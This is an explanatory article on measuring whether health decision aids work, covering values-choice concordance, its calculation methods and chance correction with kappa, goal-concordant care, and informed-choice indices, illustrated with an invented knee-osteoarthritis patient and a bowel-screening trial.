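# Measuring whether decision aids work: values-choice concordance, decisional conflict, informed choice and regret

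## What decision aids are for and why their success is hard to measure

A decision aid is a tool that states a decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps a person work out what matters to them. Most decision aids concern health. They come as booklets, videos or websites, and patients typically use one after a diagnosis and before or during the final conversation with a clinician. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest edition of a Cochrane review first published in 2003, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, including heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement. The definition also applies outside medicine, since a choice between two jobs or two care homes has much the same structure, but the evidence comes mostly from medicine, and applying it elsewhere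 is an extrapolation.

According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another. This makes them hard to evaluate. Evaluators can judge a stop-smoking programme by counting the people who quit, but they cannot judge a decision aid by how many people choose a particular option, because its makers do not hold that any one option is right for everyone who uses it.

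### A worn knee

Ruth, an invented patient, is 67 and has osteoarthritis in one knee. She must choose between replacement surgery and exercise therapy, and she cares about pain relief, surgical risk and recovery time. Surgery is expected to relieve more of her pain, but it requires a long recovery and carries a small risk of a serious complication. Exercise therapy is expected to relieve less pain, but it carries almost no risk and lets her stay mobile. The example leaves out the other options real patients have, and the fact that many try exercise first and have the operation later.

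Some trial patients in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* received a decision aid, consisting of a video and a booklet, in addition to the hospital's standard leaflet. The aid described osteoarthritis and its treatments and included interviews with people who had managed the disease with or without surgery.

Ruth's decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that the best option depends on how she weighs the benefits and harms. The idea goes back to John Wennberg, an American physician who studied why rates of medical treatment vary widely from place to place. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* recounts that differences in the amount of disease did not explain the variation. Wennberg proposed separating effective care, which rests on strong evidence and should be given to every suitable patient, from preference-sensitive care, where two or more approaches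 are defensible. *A review of decision support, risk communication and patient information tools* gives fracture repair as an example of effective care and the treatment of early prostate cancer as an example of preference-sensitive care.

The original example was an operation for enlarged prostates. In the early 1980s, its rate in the United States varied with local urologists' beliefs about its benefits, because patients usually followed their urologist's recommendation, according to *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*. Studies later in the decade showed that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual dysfunction far more often than doctors had thought. Patients on average wanted fewer operations than urologists were performing, but their values varied widely, so setting a single corrected rate for everybody would also have been a mistake.

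*How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* points out that every medical decision could be called preference-sensitive, since a patient can always choose to do nothing. Some decisions are more preference-sensitive than others, but there is no sharp boundary.

### Working out what matters

To make a decision of this kind, Ruth needs both information and a clear idea of what she wants. A values clarification method is an exercise that helps her work out what she wants. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) defines values as whatever matters to a person in the decision. These can include a feeling about an attribute (a feature on which the options differ, such as recovery time), a religious commitment, or a work schedule that leaves no room for treatment. Implicit methods only encourage the person to think about these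 things, while explicit methods give her a specific task. The main explicit methods work as follows.

| Method | What the person does | What Ruth would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Marks the importance of each attribute on a scale | Sets one slider each for pain relief, surgical risk and recovery time |
| Ranking | Puts the attributes in order of importance | Lists the three, most important first |
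| Point allocation | Spends a fixed budget of points on the attributes | Divides 100 points, so that more for pain relief leaves less for the other two |
| Conjoint tasks | Rates or chooses between invented options that combine attributes at different levels | Picks between strong relief with a long recovery and moderate relief with a short one, then faces further pairs |
| Multicriteria decision analysis | States how much each attribute matters, after which a model calculates how well each real option fits | Enters her ratings and sees whether surgery or exercise therapy suits them better |

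These exercises differ in how much they force Ruth to make trade-offs. With sliders, she can rate all three attributes as very important and learn little, whereas a points budget or a conjoint task makes her give up something on one attribute to gain on another. Witteman and colleagues classify a rating exercise as multicriteria decision analysis if the software uses her ratings to calculate and display the best-fitting option. Such a display is close to a recommendation, although it is based on her own answers.

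Many decision aids use simpler methods. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) describes 61 values clarification methods from decision aids published up to mid-2011. Weighing pros and cons was the most common type, at 46 percent, and only 39 percent of the methods explicitly showed people the result of the exercise.

Fagerlin and colleagues also point out that people facing a new and complex decision often have no stable preferences yet, which can make it hard for researchers to use their values as a yardstick. In one study they cite, men with early prostate cancer worked through a decision aid after they had already discussed their treatment with a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Within the few hours this took, almost all of them changed which attributes affected their decision.

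### Why the option chosen cannot be the score

Counting what people chose is the most obvious way to measure results after a trial, but it can't show whether they chose well, because the better option can differ from person to person. Suppose two people have Ruth's knee, the same odds and an equally good grasp of the facts. One wakes every night in pain and has family nearby to help her through a recovery. The other copes with the pain but runs a shop alone and cannot close it for weeks. If the first has surgery and the second takes up exercise, both have chosen well, but a score that favours one option would mark one of them down.

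Looking at rates across many patients does not solve this problem. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients at a clinic have an operation, and the rate stays the same after the clinic introduces a decision aid. The aid may have done nothing. Or it may have led twelve patients who would have had surgery without much thought to choose exercise, and twelve who would have put up with the pain to choose surgery, so that 24 people now have a treatment that suits them better. A fall from 40 to 30 is just as ambiguous. Patients may have learned that the operation was not worth it to them, or a lurid page on infections may have frightened them off.

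The rate of knee replacement reveals little by itself about whether a decision aid works. The scoping review *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making* reports two studies in which decision aids significantly reduced the number of knee replacements, by between 14 and 38 percent, and another that found no significant reduction. Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 11th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, followed patients in several American health systems between 2012 and 2015 and concluded that decision aids in routine use may not lead to fewer hip and knee operations. A health insurer might read the first two results as success and the others as failure. But a further study in the scoping review examined whether a decision aid could improve Black patients' access to knee replacement, where the hoped-for change was an increase.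 Good, Krall and colleagues (2026), in *Racial Differences in Utilization*, describe the differences in the use of knee replacement among Black patients with severe osteoarthritis as well documented. If some of those patients would want the operation once they knew what it offered, a decision aid that raised the rate among them would be working as intended.

A single trial can find opposite effects in different groups. Witteman and colleagues list a trial by Myers of 199 men deciding whether to have prostate cancer screening. A values clarification method lowered screening overall, but screening rose among African American men and fell among white men. The overall rate does not show which of these changes, if either, brought the men closer to what they wanted.

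Public health authorities still have an interest in uptake, which can conflict with informed choice. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, acknowledge that well-informed people may decline colon cancer screening even though it prolongs life, and that health systems which pay doctors for high screening rates will then be at odds with the purpose of the decision aid. They count this among the possible adverse effects of decision aids, though whether it is adverse depends on whose goals the evaluator adopts.

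Sepucha and colleagues give three arguments against judging decision aids by patients' later health, though it seems a more serious candidate than uptake. First, a preference-sensitive decision by definition has no clearly superior option, so nobody should expect better decisions to improve health across the board. Second, many of these decisions are bets, and a bet should be judged by its odds rather than its result. If Ruth has surgery for good reasons and suffers a rare complication, that is a reason to improve the operation, not evidence that she decided badly. Third, a health score requires a common standard, such as that longer life is always better, and people do not share one. Some patients refuse chemotherapy because they would rather avoid its side effects than gain a little time.

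Because a good decision can turn out badly by chance, one patient's health is weak evidence of how good the decision was. This is less of a problem in a trial that randomizes several hundred people, since bad luck should fall about equally on both groups and would be an unlikely explanation for a lasting difference in health between them. But patients also differ in what they count as a good outcome, and a larger sample doesn't solve that problem. More pain in one group could mean that more of its members preferred pain to an operation. Researchers would need a record of what each person was hoping for to tell, and the 2024 Cochrane review accordingly includes health outcomes linked to preferences, though only among its secondary outcomes.

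### Process, choice and aftermath

With uptake and raw health results ruled out as measures of success, researchers can look at how a person decided, whether the choice suits that person, or what happens afterwards. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) looked at all three in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, a trial of 129 people considering knee replacement. They compared an AI-enabled decision aid with educational material alone, and measured how far patient and clinician shared the decision, the quality of the decision, and later the patients' physical function.

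Two bodies of work did most to settle which of these should count. The older is the Ottawa Decision Support Framework, which Annette O'Connor and colleagues in Canada set out in the 1990s. It starts from decisional needs, which are deficits that can harm a decision: too little knowledge, unrealistic expectations, unclear values, or a lack of support. Its central claim is that meeting these needs improves decisions. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *The Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF)* (2020) therefore puts two outcomes first, the quality of the decision (informed, and based on the person's values) and the quality of the process (fewer unmet needs). Whether people carry out their choice and use health services appropriately is secondary. Regret is an optional outcome for decisions where it is likely.

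The framework also offers a way to keep using uptake as a measure. Use of a treatment becomes more appropriate when fewer people get an option that informed patients like them do not value, and more people get an option that such patients do value. This criterion is sensible, but an evaluator can apply it only after finding out what informed patients value, so uptake cannot replace a measure of values.

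The Ottawa ranking is partly a practical choice. The institute explains that the primary outcomes use the measures most sensitive to decision support, and *20th Anniversary Ottawa Decision Support Framework* (2020) reports that the revisers dropped secondary outcomes that were unlikely to improve across a range of decisions. However, a measure may be sensitive to decision support but matter little to the people making the decisions.

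The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a group of researchers founded in 2003, reached a similar position through evidence reviews and a structured survey of expert opinion. Sepucha and colleagues describe a good process under its criteria as one in which the person recognises that there is a decision to make, feels informed, is clear about what matters most, discusses this with clinicians and takes part in deciding. Decision quality is a separate concept, defined as the extent to which patients are informed and receive treatment that reflects their goals and preferences. Feeling informed is therefore part of the process, while being informed, which researchers check with factual questions, is part of decision quality. If Ruth is confident but wrong about the risks of surgery, she could score well on process and badly on decision quality.

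This definition still leaves open whether the person must get the chosen option. Sepucha, Thomson and colleagues, in the earlier 2012 version of *Establishing the Effectiveness*, note that some definitions require only that the decision match the person's informed values, while others also require that the person get the option. If Ruth chooses surgery and no surgeon will operate, her decision meets the first kind of definition but not the second, through no fault of the decision aid.

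Although the definition is agreed, trials less often measure its harder half, values-choice concordance, which is how well the chosen option matches the person's stated values. In *Are We Improving?*, Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021) examined 49 newer trials and found that 38 measured some part of the process, 36 measured knowledge, and only 12 measured values-choice concordance. They add that real decisions also depend on other people, emotion and practical constraints, and that a good medical decision is harder to define than the theoretical frameworks tend to assume.

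### Five views of a good decision

The measures now in use rest on five different views of what makes a decision good, and these can lead to different judgments of the same person on the same day. On the first view, fit with values, Ruth decides well if she takes the option that her own values favor. The second, informed consistency, requires that she know the essential facts and act in line with her attitude to the option. The third, felt clarity, requires that she feel informed, supported, sure of her values and certain of her choice. The fourth, absence of regret, can only be judged later and requires that she not come to wish she had chosen otherwise. The fifth, sound deliberation, requires that she consider the options and her reasons carefully, whichever treatment she then chooses.

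## Judging a choice by its fit with the person's values

The idea that Ruth decides well if she chooses the option that best fits her values comes mainly from members of the IPDAS Collaboration, including Karen Sepucha, Annette O'Connor and Glyn Elwyn. Sepucha and colleagues conclude that, because no option is best for everybody, an aid succeeds to the extent that it helps people get the outcomes they most want and avoid those they most dislike. If that is the purpose of an aid, values-choice concordance is the result to measure. Knowledge still matters, because a choice that matches values formed on false information is worth little.

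Measuring concordance can also reveal failures that a knowledge test would miss, because people who know the facts may still choose against their own values. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, give two examples. People prefer an operation with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate, although the odds are identical. And women at high risk of breast cancer viewed the preventive drug tamoxifen more favorably if they had read about its risks before its benefits. Such women could answer every factual question correctly and still make a different choice because of the order in which they read the information.

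Early breast cancer suits this approach well, because most patients can have either a mastectomy or a lumpectomy with radiation, and survival is the same. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, developed a questionnaire for this decision that measures what a woman knows and how well her operation matches her goals.

The IPDAS review by Sepucha and colleagues divides the measurement into three steps: finding out what the person wants, recording which option she chose or received, and calculating how well the two fit. The first step assumes that people have values to report before anyone asks, which critics dispute. Even researchers who accept this assumption calculate the fit in very different ways.

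### Five ways to calculate the match

Suppose Ruth rates the importance of three attributes from 0 to 10, giving pain relief 9, avoiding surgical risk 8 and a short recovery 7. Researchers have scored how well each treatment performs on each attribute, from 0 (poor) to 1 (good). Ruth chooses surgery and has it. Did she choose in line with her values?

The simplest method considers only the attribute that the person puts first. Ruth rates pain relief highest and surgery relieves more pain, so her choice of surgery is concordant. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues used a version of this rule in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), an online experiment with 282 people who had a history of cancer. Participants imagined having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. Most of them ranked six attributes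 of the treatments, and the researchers used the top-ranked attribute to predict which treatment each would choose. If a participant ranked survival first, the researchers used the second attribute instead.

That exception is sensible, because the chances of survival were about equal and could not favour either treatment. The same problem arises in the breast surgery study, where 88 percent of the women gave the highest possible rating to keeping the cancer from coming back in the breast. An attribute that nearly everyone puts first does little to distinguish people's values, but researchers who leave it out are deciding which of a person's values will count.

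The top-attribute rule also discards most of what Ruth reported. Her ratings are nearly equal, and if she gave surgical risk a 10 next week, the expected option would switch to exercise. Ratings do change over time. In the breast surgery study, some of the women rated the same goals again about four weeks later. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, their answers scored 0.87 for keeping the breast but only 0.61 for avoiding the hassle of radiation.

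A weighted sum uses all three ratings. The researcher multiplies the importance of each attribute by the option's performance on it, then adds the products.

| Attribute | Importance to Ruth | Surgery | Exercise therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 9 | 9 × 1.0 = 9.0 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Avoiding surgical risk | 8 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 8 × 1.0 = 8.0 |
| Short recovery | 7 | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 |
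| Total | | 12.0 | 18.8 |

Exercise now scores well above surgery, so Ruth's surgery is discordant, although neither her ratings nor her treatment has changed. Surgery gains 4.5 points on pain relief but loses 6.4 on risk and 4.9 on recovery. No rating of pain relief could reverse the result, because with her other two ratings at 8 and 7, Ruth would have to rate pain relief at nearly 23 on a scale that ends at 10.

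The sum assumes that a strength on one attribute can compensate for a weakness on another. Bansback and colleagues built their decision aid on this assumption. Users divide a budget of importance among the attributes and rate each option on each attribute. The program multiplies each rating by the attribute's importance, adds the results and preselects the option with the highest total. Many people think about a knee this way. But if constant pain would spoil everything else in Ruth's life, no reduction in recovery time can make up for it, and the top-attribute rule describes her better. Her three ratings are consistent with either way of thinking, so we can't tell from them which rule to use.

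The result also depends on inputs that Ruth did not choose, such as the 0.5 that exercise earns for pain relief. That figure might need to be lower for a patient with a more damaged joint. The list of attributes also affects the scores. If a researcher split recovery into "time off my feet" and "time before I can drive", and Ruth gave each a 7, exercise would gain another 6.3 points and surgery 1.4. Bansback and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such a calculation rests on assumptions and inaccurate inputs, and that the option it ranks highest may not be the best course for a particular patient.

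A third method uses data from other patients, rather than performance scores, to estimate how values and treatments go together. Sepucha and colleagues applied it to breast surgery in a postal survey of women treated at four American cancer centres. The women rated the importance of various goals from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, here mastectomy rather than lumpectomy. Three goals were clearly associated with treatment. Each extra point of importance multiplied the odds of mastectomy by 1.88 for removing the breast for peace of mind, 1.23 for avoiding radiation, and 0.79 for keeping the breast.

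The researchers used these estimates to calculate each woman's probability of having a mastectomy, given her goals and disease stage. They expected a mastectomy if the probability was 0.5 or higher and a lumpectomy if it was lower. A woman counted as concordant if she had the operation they expected, and 89 percent did.

The cut-off makes the result easy to report but hides how close some of the decisions were. A woman with a probability of 0.51 and another with 0.99 are both discordant if they have a lumpectomy, though the two operations were almost equally suitable for the first. The weighted sum has a similar defect, since it favors an option that scores 15.1 over one that scores 15.0. When the options are almost equally good for someone (near-equipoise), a mismatch is weak evidence about how well she chose.

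In the fourth method, the researcher asks which treatment the person prefers and checks whether she got it, leaving out attributes. If Ruth told the clinic that she wanted surgery and then had surgery, her treatment is concordant, whatever she said about risk and recovery. This works well for finding patients whose wishes a health system has overridden. It is a much weaker test of a decision aid, because researchers take the preference as given. If Ruth misread the leaflet or simply repeated her surgeon's opinion, her treatment would still count as concordant.

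The stated preference and the regression tend to agree. Among the breast surgery patients, the average predicted probability of mastectomy was 0.70 for those who said they had preferred it, 0.30 for those who were unsure and 0.08 for those who had preferred lumpectomy. The method based on goals therefore partly reflects what the women wanted, although an average of 0.70 leaves room for many individual disagreements.

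Researchers can also ask the person whether her treatment fitted her wishes. She can then consider things that no list of attributes includes, such as a sister's bad experience with the same operation. But she is judging her own choice, and people who have had an operation have reasons to believe they wanted it. Their answers may be hard to distinguish from general satisfaction.

### How much agreement chance produces

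Some of the matches behind a high percentage, such as the 89 percent in the breast surgery study, will be due to chance. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have values that favour option A, and 80 percent of all patients choose A for reasons unrelated to their values, perhaps because it comes first on the form. Of the 80 whose values favour A, 64 will choose it, and of the 20 whose values favour B, 4 will choose B. That makes 68 of the 100 patients concordant, even though values and choices are unrelated.

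Researchers can correct for this with kappa, a statistic that compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the example both figures are 0.68, so kappa is 0. If 84 of the 100 patients had matched, kappa would be 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5, which means agreement would be halfway between chance and perfect. *The congruence between the preferred and actual places of death*, a study of people with terminal cancer in China, used kappa to compare where patients had last said they wanted to die with where they died. It interpreted kappa using conventional bands, such as 0.41 to 0.60 for moderate agreement and above 0.80 for almost perfect agreement.

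Agreement in the breast surgery study remains fairly high after this correction. Of the 383 women in the model, 272 had a lumpectomy, so predicting lumpectomy for everyone, regardless of their goals, would have been right 71 percent of the time. Sepucha and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted 82 percent of mastectomies and 93 percent of lumpectomies, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.75. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the agreement, but the 89 percent figure overstates how much the women's goals add to the prediction.

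A randomized trial removes the problem only if the two groups choose each option at similar rates, because only then does chance inflate concordance equally in both. In the same example of 100 patients, 80 have values that favour A. If half of the patients choose A at random without an aid, 50 are concordant. If an aid pushes people toward A without helping anyone think about their values, so that 80 percent choose it, concordance rises to 68 percent. If the aid persuaded everyone to choose A, concordance would rise to 80 percent, and kappa would still be 0.

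That rise is partly real, because more people do end up with the treatment that suits them, and a health service might reasonably be pleased. But a leaflet recommending A to everyone could have raised concordance just as much, while leaving all 20 people whose values favour B with the wrong treatment. Raw concordance measures how many people got an option that fits their values, while kappa measures whether choices vary with those values. Decision aids exist because people's values differ, so an evaluator who reports only the raw percentage could mistake a persuasive leaflet for a good aid.

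Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Suppose values favour A in 95 of 100 people and 95 choose A, with four mismatches in each direction. Agreement is 92 percent, yet kappa is only about 0.16, which counts as slight agreement. Because so few people favour or choose the other option, a handful of mismatches lowers kappa sharply. Researchers would do better to publish the full two-by-two table of favoured and chosen options, from which readers can calculate both figures.

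### When other patients set the standard

Correcting for chance does not solve a deeper problem with the regression method. The model's weights come from what patients in the sample chose, so the method compares each patient with the group's pattern of choices without measuring whether those choices were good.

Suppose two clinics treat patients with knees like Ruth's, and researchers fit a logistic regression in each to predict surgery. The model adds up the log-odds of surgery, then converts them to a probability. In the first clinic, the log-odds are −1, plus 0.5 for each point of importance a patient gives to pain relief, minus 0.2 for each point given to surgical risk or recovery. Ruth's ratings of 9, 8 and 7 give log-odds of 0.5, or a 62 percent probability of surgery. In the second clinic, the surgeons are more cautious, and each point for pain relief adds only 0.3. Ruth's log-odds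 there are −1.3, and her probability is 21 percent. Her operation is therefore concordant at the first clinic but discordant at the second, even though her knee and her values are the same.

Bad practice could even raise the score. If every surgeon at a hospital steered anxious patients toward mastectomy, anxiety would predict mastectomy very well, and the model would fit closely. An anxious woman who resisted and had the lumpectomy she wanted would then count as a mismatch. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, stating that the score measures how well the model fits the data and applies to groups rather than individuals. They designed the instrument to compare hospitals and clinicians, and it can help identify places where patients' goals have no bearing on which operation they get, which means something has gone wrong. A high score is harder to interpret, because treatment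 can vary with patients' goals without varying in the right way. The researchers could check whether each goal was associated with the expected operation, and five of six were, but such a check can't establish how much weight a goal should have had.

The timing of the survey also complicates the result, because the women answered about two and a half years after their diagnosis, when their treatment could have changed how they described their goals. Nearly 11 percent skipped the question about removing the breast for peace of mind, and 94 percent of those who skipped it had had a lumpectomy. Perhaps the question seemed irrelevant to women who had kept their breast. If other women fitted their answers to the operation they had, the match between goals and treatment would look better than it was at the time of the decision. Sepucha and colleagues cite an earlier study by Collins and others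 of newly diagnosed patients who had watched a decision aid but had not yet met their surgeon. The same three goals predicted treatment in that group, which suggests that hindsight did not create the pattern, though it may have strengthened it.

As a further test of the score, the researchers compared confidence and regret, expecting women with concordant treatment to be more confident and have fewer regrets. Confidence was almost identical, at 9.12 out of 10 for women whose treatment matched and 9.07 for those whose treatment did not. In the matched group, 91 percent would definitely or probably have the same operation again, against 85 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Sepucha and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone was too satisfied for a difference to show. They may be right, but the study then provides no independent evidence that a mismatch on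 this score was bad for the women.

### What reviewers found when they compared definitions

In 2010, Karen Sepucha and Elissa Ozanne reviewed how studies defined and measured concordance and recommended ways to standardize both. Two years later, the breast surgery paper cited their review to support its statement that no standard approach existed. Winn, Ozanne and Sepucha updated the review in 2015 and sorted the studies by two features. The first is whether researchers establish what the person wants from her goals, from the treatment she names, or from a calculation based on her answers. The second is whether they compare this with the treatment she had or the one somebody intended. Different combinations can give different results for the same patient, as Ruth's case shows.

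Among the 86 trials in the IPDAS review, Sepucha and colleagues found 13 that reported concordance. Two calculated the percentage of patients who received the treatment they had said they preferred. Two used regression. One compared screened and unscreened men's answers to a single question about how worried they were about dying of prostate cancer. Six used versions of the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), which adds a test of knowledge. In some versions, patients counted as successes if they knew enough, felt clear about their values and could name a preferred option, even if that option did not fit their goals, because the two were never compared.

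A later edition of the Cochrane review had similar results. Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values*, found that 18 of 115 trials measured values congruence, another name for concordance. Eight used the MMIC, seven used various other methods, and the reviewers could not tell how the other three had measured it. The conclusion depended on the measure, since the pooled benefit of decision aids was statistically significant in the MMIC trials but not in the few others that the reviewers could combine.

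*Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference abstract from the same project, reported that concordance among patients who had not used a decision aid averaged 38 percent, ranging from 12 to 67 percent across trials. Some of that spread must arise because some decisions are harder than others. But measures that count a choice as concordant only if the patient is also knowledgeable will produce lower figures than measures based on the match alone, so the average does not show how many patients choose against their values.

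Newer trials are not much more consistent in how they measure concordance. Trenaman and colleagues found 12 concordance measures in the 49 trials they reviewed, and for seven of these the trial reports cited no existing measure. By contrast, 50 of the 55 measures of the decision process had already been published. Only one of the 12 concordance measures was reported with evidence of validity, meaning evidence that it measures what it claims to. The reviewers looked only at the trial reports, so some of the missing evidence may exist elsewhere. They also warn that validity applies to the data and their interpretation in a particular setting, not permanently to a questionnaire, so researchers need to show it again for each use.

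Even within one experiment, concordance may be measured differently from group to group. Yılmaz and colleagues tested whether a conjoint exercise, in which people compare invented treatments, leads to more concordant preferences than a ranking exercise or no exercise. In the conjoint group, they worked out the expected treatment from the attribute with the highest value in the conjoint results. In the other two groups, they used the top-ranked attribute. Concordance was highest in the conjoint group, but the different rule may account for some of the difference. The researchers devised the measure after collecting their data, and they advise caution about the result.

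"Concordance" can refer to a different comparison elsewhere in medicine. *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* describes a method for psoriasis that uses conjoint analysis to find each patient's preferred treatment and compares it with the doctor's recommendation. This tests the advice before anyone has acted on it. In dementia research, the comparison is often between two people. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a scoping review, found that most studies examined whether relatives or other surrogates could predict what a patient would want. None of the studies defined concordance for use beyond its own purposes.

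### Goal-concordant care

Researchers who study serious illness and old age use a related measure, goal-concordant care, meaning care that matches what the patient hopes to achieve. A patient may want above all to be comfortable, to stay at home or to live until a grandchild's wedding. These goals apply to many treatments over months of care, so there may be no single choice to compare with them.

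*Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* (Chua, Berler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies in which patients or their caregivers reported on this match. The studies contained 67 measures, 44 of them distinct. The review extended Winn and colleagues' scheme to ten possible designs, and the measures used seven of them. None of the measures calculated a preferred treatment from the patient's answers, as the weighted sum does for Ruth.

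The most common design by far, used in 40 of the 67 measures, has the patient name a goal and later rate how far she has achieved it. Someone with incontinence might name sleeping through the night. The rating captures what patients care about, but like any health outcome it reflects the treatment and the patient's luck as well as the decision.

Thirteen of the measures included no questions about goals, only an overall judgment, such as how far the care had followed the patient's wishes. In 17 of the 67, only a caregiver answered, sometimes after the patient had died, so the caregiver had to judge both what the patient wanted and whether she got it. Thirty-seven measures relied entirely on the respondent's report. Another 26 calculated the match, usually by simple comparison, but only one of them used an agreement statistic such as kappa.

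That is a serious omission, because ordinary care may match most patients' wishes by default. *Prevalence and Correlates of Preference-Concordant Care Among Hospitalized People Receiving Maintenance Dialysis* analysed the answers of 213 patients. Those who wanted treatment to focus on relieving pain and discomfort had much lower odds of reporting that their care matched their preferences (adjusted odds ratio 0.15). A plausible explanation is that hospitals tend to treat disease aggressively unless someone objects. Patients who want aggressive treatment then get it whether or not anyone asks them, so average concordance can be high even if patients who want something else often don't get it.

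### Defending and standardizing the measure

Supporters of concordance can reasonably answer much of this. They can accept that a mismatch does not prove that an individual chose badly, since every list of values is incomplete. The breast surgery instrument deliberately leaves out a husband's wishes, so a woman who gave them great weight could look inconsistent without being so. In a large randomized trial, such private reasons should be about equally common in both groups. If researchers apply the same rule to both groups, a difference in concordance that remains after allowing for chance would be evidence that the aid had helped people act on their values. This would not show which rule is correct, but a difference found under several rules would be hard to dismiss.

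The reviewers' proposals deal mainly with consistency and reporting. In the IPDAS review, Sepucha and colleagues call for a core set of standard measures and recommend instruments designed for particular decisions, including one for osteoarthritis of the hip and knee. Munro and colleagues describe standardization as a research priority. Trenaman and colleagues want journals to adopt SUNDAE, a 2018 checklist for reporting evaluations of decision aids. Its items include a description of how the study's measures perform. Chua and colleagues recommend testing the validity of each way of measuring goal concordance before choosing one.

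A checklist would show how studies differ but would not remove the differences. To make results comparable, researchers would also need to choose the rule for judging fit before they see the data, use it in every group, and record people's values before the treatment has had time to influence them. They would also have to decide whether to count the option a person chose, which is what a trial of a decision aid needs, or the one she received, which is what a hospital needs when checking whether patients get what they want.

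## Judging a choice by knowledge and consistency

Supporters of concordance accept that a match between a person's values and choice is worth little if those values rest on false information. Informed-choice indices include this condition in the score, so a choice consistent with the person's values counts only if the person also knows the essential facts.

Researchers test patients' knowledge with factual questions because people judge their own knowledge badly. Someone who has never heard of a complication, for example, cannot notice that they don't know about it. In a 2013 memorandum, Sepucha and colleagues describe a national telephone survey of more than 3,000 adults aged 40 and over about nine common medical decisions. How informed people felt was not correlated with how well they could answer factual questions about the decision.

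### Eight combinations, two of them informed

Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001) introduced the best-known index, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), in *A measure of informed choice*. They built it on the definition that an informed choice is "based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the decision-maker's values and behaviourally implemented". They developed it for pregnant women deciding whether to have screening for Down's syndrome, and most of its later users also study screening.

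Eight multiple-choice questions test what the woman knows, and four items with seven-point scales record her attitude to having the test. The researchers then check whether she had it. They classify her knowledge as good or poor and her attitude as positive or negative. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 systematic reviews, reports that the cut-offs were the medians. A woman needed a score above 4 for good knowledge and above 22 for a positive attitude.

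Now suppose that a bowel-screening kit arrives in Ruth's post. The three splits produce eight possible results:

| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Takes the test | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | Yes | Informed |
| Good | Negative | No | Informed |
| Good | Positive | No | Uninformed |
| Good | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |
| Poor | Positive | Yes | Uninformed |
| Poor | Negative | No | Uninformed |
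| Poor | Positive | No | Uninformed |
| Poor | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |

The index counts an informed refusal the same as an informed acceptance, so it is a fairer measure than uptake for a decision with no single right answer. The label "uninformed" is misleading in the third and fourth rows, where Ruth knows the facts but acts against her attitude.

Some choices will count as informed by chance. If each of the three splits were even and unrelated to the other two, each row would have a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Two rows count as informed, so the index would be 25 percent even if nobody's attitude affected what they did. For uneven splits, the figure expected by chance is:

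share informed = K × [A × U + (1 − A) × (1 − U)]

If knowledge, attitude and uptake were unrelated, the expected share of informed choices would be K × [AU + (1 − A)(1 − U)], where K is the share of people with good knowledge, A the share with a positive attitude and U the share who take the test. If half the people know enough, 90 percent are positive and 90 percent take the test, this gives 0.5 × 0.82, or 41 percent. An index of 40 percent could therefore be well above chance in one screening programme and no better than chance in another.

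### A bowel-screening trial

*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Trevena and colleagues, 2010) reported a trial of 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 with little formal education. Every participant received a home kit for detecting hidden blood in the stool. A third also received the national screening programme's standard booklet. The rest received an illustrated decision aid and a DVD, and half of this group also received a list of questions to ask a doctor. Interviewers telephoned everyone two weeks later.

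| | Standard booklet | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score (out of 12) | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Positive attitude to the test | 65% | 51% |
| Completed the test | 75% | 59% |
| Informed choice | 12% | 34% |

The share of informed choices almost tripled, but test uptake fell by 16 percentage points, so an evaluator who counted only completed tests would have judged the decision aid a failure.

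In *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial published with the trial, Bekker (2010) came close to that conclusion. She pointed out that the test reduces deaths from bowel cancer and that screening programmes exist to increase uptake. In her view, decision aids belong where the evidence does not favour one option, preferences are central or the options carry serious risks. For bowel screening she preferred "informed uptake", in which material explains the benefits and risks clearly but also encourages people to take the test.

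Bekker and Smith's team also explained the fall differently. Smith and colleagues thought that people might have declined because they now understood how small the benefit was for any one person. Bekker suggested that the aid gave too much space to risk, or that the extra thinking made people less motivated to do a test that many find distasteful. The index cannot show which explanation is right. One man might decline after weighing the small benefit, and another because the booklet left him thinking about stool samples, but both would count as informed if they had good knowledge, a negative attitude and no test.

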